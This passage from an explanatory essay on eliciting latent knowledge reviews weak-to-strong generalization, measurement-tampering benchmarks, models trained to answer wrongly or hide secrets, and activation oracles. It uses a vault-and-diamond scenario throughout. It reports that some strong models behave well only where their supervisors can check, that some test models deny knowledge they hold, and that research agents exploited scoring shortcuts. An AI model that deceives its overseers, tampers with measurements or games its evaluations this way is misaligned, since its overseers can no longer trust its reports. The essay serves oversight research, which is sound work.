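Researchers can measure how often training copies a weaker model's mistakes, but no published experiment appears to test the whole chain, from a base reporter for M₁ through several concept maps to a fact that only the strongest predictor knows. The closest work on a single map is *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, which lists 18 of its 42 pairs of language models as running from a bigger model to a smaller one. It measures size by number of layers, so some of these maps may run from a weaker model to a stronger one. For example, one runs from a 36-layer Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion.

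Other experiments test parts of the argument. In some, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In others, they try to extract a model's knowledge when its answers or training data are wrong.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI put a weak model in the human's place to supply labels instead of concepts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had small models supervise large ones:

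1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task.
2. Let it label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

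In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures for a newer network, DINO. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. DINO reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. With AlexNet's labels, DINO therefore closed 7.6 points, or 41.5%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and DINO's accuracy with correct labels.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The table shows the share of the gap that students recovered with plain training and the effect of the method that helped most.

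| Task | Plain training | Method that helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Often over 50% for the largest students | Reinforce the student's own predictions, even against the weak labels | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Go through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for larger students |
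| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | First train on the replies without the preferences | 10–20 percentage points higher |

These results give the link claim some support, because students often gave right answers where their supervisors had given wrong ones. But a task label is much less specific than a concept map's target. The student must infer which concept a yes-or-no label stands for, while the map must match thousands of M₁'s activations, including those that represent M₁'s mistakes.

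The language models had also been trained on a great deal of human text, so they already had the concepts that the labels referred to. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic. The DINO experiment partly avoids the problem because DINO was trained on images without any labels, which makes it closer to a video predictor.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and recover none of the gap. The students in these experiments had limited data and still copied some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with a 70% accurate supervisor on 70% of examples. In many cases, the students agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more examples than the supervisors got right, which is only possible if they shared some wrong answers.

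Accuracy also fell during training when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. This is a reason to doubt that training a concept map on a million more pairs of states would help.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is a concern for the chain, because neighbouring predictors are close in ability and so may copy more of each other's mistakes. Part of the effect may come from similar models making the same mistakes independently, which would not harm the chain.

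Burns and colleagues then varied how easy the mistakes were to imitate. They took a medium-sized language model's internal features on science questions. They gave the supervisor only some of these features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly.

| Mistakes in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Those of a supervisor that uses some of the student's features | The student was hardly better than the supervisor |
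| Random, at the same rate | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| Those of such a supervisor, with random mistakes added | The student was about as accurate as the supervisor without the random mistakes |

In the third case, training removed the noise and kept the systematic mistakes. M₁'s mistakes about looped recordings are systematic. If M₁ is an early snapshot of M₂, the two may also share many features.

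Another test made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the method that reinforces the student's own predictions, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, and the margin of error around the 5% included zero. M₂'s state normally contains the video, so M₁'s verdict may also be easy for a map to compute. Of these experiments, this one is the strongest evidence against the link claim.

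A student model can repeat the mistakes in its weak labels and still represent more accurate information internally. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had trained on weak labels, so the weak labels had made the right answers easier for a probe to extract. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

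### Short steps and easy examples

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of models on chess puzzles. A small model labelled puzzles to train a larger one, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one, through three rounds of training. Accuracy kept rising as the final model grew, whereas it levelled off when the small model's labels were used to train the final model directly. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

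In chess, students recovered a smaller share of the gap as it widened, so several short steps worked better than one long one. On the other tasks, the share stayed about the same or rose. Before building a chain, engineers could train maps across a few gaps of different sizes to see whether shorter steps help enough to justify the extra training.

The chess result mildly supports using short steps, but it hardly tests the composition claim. Each model learned from the labels of the one below it, much as each reporter in a sequence would label examples for the next. The experiment did not translate a state down through several models, and its success over three rounds is weak evidence that twenty rounds would work.

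The base claim needs a reporter that learns from cases people understand and still works in harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models only on easy examples with correct labels. Models trained on easy chess puzzles, such as those rated below 1200, often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. Results were much better on the language tasks, where models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples did very well overall. A base reporter's task is probably more like the language tasks, because it only has to read a conclusion that M₁ has already reached, whereas a hard chess puzzle requires new calculation.

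### Which mistakes a student inherits

Later theory helps explain these results. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features to its supervisor's labels. In the simplest case, its average squared error is

error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student's features can express

In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 when its features can't express the largest mistakes and 6 when they can.

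A linear concept map trained on squared error is a student of this kind, with M₂'s activations as its features and M₁'s state as its labels. In the earlier numerical example, M₂'s activation for hidden thefts exactly expresses M₁'s mistake about the diamond, so the map learns the mistake fully if enough of these thefts remain in the training data. If M₂ had no activations that could express the theft, no linear map could report it. So for linear maps, the result counts directly against the link claim unless engineers remove M₁'s mistakes from the data.

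Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. They describe two possible worlds that have the same inputs, weak labels and student, and differ only in the unknown truth. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. More unlabelled examples would not show which world is real.

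Correct labels can be used to choose among several supervisors. The number needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students are still unresolved, not on how many features the students have. In tests on staged thefts, a fairly small number of correct labels might therefore be enough to show which of a few candidate maps is best, though the staged thefts may not resemble the ones that matter.

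*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a good student needs a supervisor that is accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A good looped recording makes M₁ both wrong and confident. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues) identifies a related danger, that the student becomes confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. Reinforcing the student's own predictions could make this worse.

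Other results are more favourable to the link claim. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares students with their supervisors and with strong models trained on correct labels. The students generalised more like the strong models than like their supervisors, though they had also learned some information that only the supervisors had. This suggests that weak labels mostly bring out knowledge the student already has.

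Good average results could hide the failure that matters in the vault. *Super(ficial)-alignment* raises the concern that a strong model may behave well in areas its weak supervisor knows about and badly elsewhere. The paper studies this as a form of deception in training where some goals may conflict. A concept map that simulates M₁ would produce a similar pattern even though it has no goals.

One response, proposed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, is to vary the quality of supervision on purpose, tell the language model during training how good the supervision is, and then ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC's objection to learning from better and better judges also applies, since the model might only simulate a very good evaluator.

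A weak model can also give feedback instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticised a stronger model's answers to help it improve them. This helped even on AIME mathematics competition problems, where the weaker model solved 40% at the first attempt and the stronger one about 72%, though poor criticism helped less. A strong model can ignore a mistaken comment, whereas training penalises a concept map for every difference from M₁'s state.

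### Training methods designed by AI

The highest scores now come from methods that AI agents invented. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a student with 4 billion. The newsletter Import AI covered it in April 2026. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

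One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates true from false. It then gives little weight to examples where this direction and the weak label disagree. The corresponding step in the vault would be to discard pairs where M₂ and M₁ disagree about the diamond, which are the pairs with wrong targets. But engineers would first have to find M₂'s representation of the diamond, which is much of the original problem.

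Another method recovered 75%. It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best match how the student groups them. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but it might keep M₁'s mistakes about looped recordings. If M₂ groups those recordings together and M₁ labels them all "present", the wrong labels match the grouping perfectly.

The methods didn't always transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

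The agents could also submit predictions for scoring against correct labels as often as they liked. They found shortcuts on the other two tasks. For instance, they found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often right. In a real vault, engineers would have no such scores for thefts that nobody can detect. The 97% is good evidence that better training methods exist, but much weaker evidence that engineers could recognise one without knowing the truth.

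### When the measurements are wrong

The weak models above mostly make mistakes because they lack ability, whereas a thief in the vault causes mistakes deliberately. To study such cases, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Every example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are always right in a "trusted" set, but in an "untrusted" set, tampering sometimes makes all of them positive when the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to separate real successes from fake ones without seeing the truth for any untrusted example.

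One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code on it. The three measurements are the greatest hardness in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and earlier code has made the vault report full shine and print a false description. The training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake successes.

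A language model first learns to predict the measurements, much as the strong predictor learns to forecast the camera's video. Roger and colleagues then tried several ways of reading the truth from its activations:

- **Trusted probe:** train a probe only on the trusted examples.
- **Inconsistency probe:** train a probe to recognise examples where the measurements disagree, since a partly successful attempt at tampering may resemble a fully successful one.
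- **Dirtiness probe:** train a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes look even less like the trusted ones than real successes do.
- **Concept erasure:** remove the direction in the activations that predicts whether all the measurements are positive, then train a probe on what remains.

| Dataset | What the detector has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
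| Diamond in a vault | Whether a program leaves the diamond in place | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI really makes its target profit | The inconsistency probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | The inconsistency and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether code that passes its tests is really correct | No method was much better than the baselines |

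Probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the untrusted ones, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. This is a reason for caution about the base claim, because the base reporter would also train on cases that people understand. The other probes succeeded, which shows that a model trained only to predict measurements can still contain information about tampering.

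These experiments read a single model directly, so they don't test the link or composition claim. The inconsistency probe also needs several separate measurements and some failed attempts at tampering. In the text and function datasets, failed attempts leave no strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* says that tampering is probably the most important and tractable part of eliciting a model's knowledge. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* adds that detecting tampering is more likely to work than full weak-to-strong generalization. A reader of the first post objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. The SmartVault, with its many sensors, is one of the easier cases.

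### Models that answer wrongly on purpose

Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, separated a model's knowledge from its answers in another way. They used 12 datasets to train 96 "quirky" language models that make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on prompts that the models answered truthfully and applied the probes to the "Bob" prompts. A probe that detects the truth, rather than the answer the model is about to give, would remain accurate on these.

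The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it had trained on. These results are evidence for the base claim. They are also encouraging about M₂, whose state has to represent a theft that its predicted video doesn't show.

The probes worked best in the middle layers, but Gorbett and Jana's maps between language models worked only at the last one or two layers. The layers where the truth is easiest to read may therefore not be the easiest to translate. Kim and colleagues' success with middle layers suggests that choosing models carefully can reduce this mismatch.

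The quirky models are an easier case than the vault because each had learned the right answers before further training taught it to give wrong ones. The name "Bob" also marks exactly when the errors occur. M₁'s errors have no such marker, and it computes the wrong answer about a looped recording because it hasn't learned the right one. The link claim depends on what happens when that wrong answer becomes a map's training target, which the quirky models don't test.

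Later work has used models that conceal particular facts. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models that know and use a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowledge is so easy to extract from earlier test models that a method's success on them proves little.

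### Readers that answer in words

A base reporter should answer many questions, while a probe answers only one. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only the equivalent of 10 hours on one graphics processor. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that such oracles can recover information that a model learned in fine-tuning, even when the input text doesn't contain it.

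The same work found that an oracle given further training on activations from models that use a secret word without disclosing it could develop a blind spot for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading them. If engineers gave a base reporter extra training on unusual thefts, they would need to check that it could still read the concepts it had read before.

Each oracle in *Activation Oracles* reads the model whose activations it trained on, or a fine-tuned version of that model. Researchers could adapt the earlier test of the link claim to language models, replacing M₁'s probe with an oracle for a small model. Applying two maps in a row would also test the composition claim.
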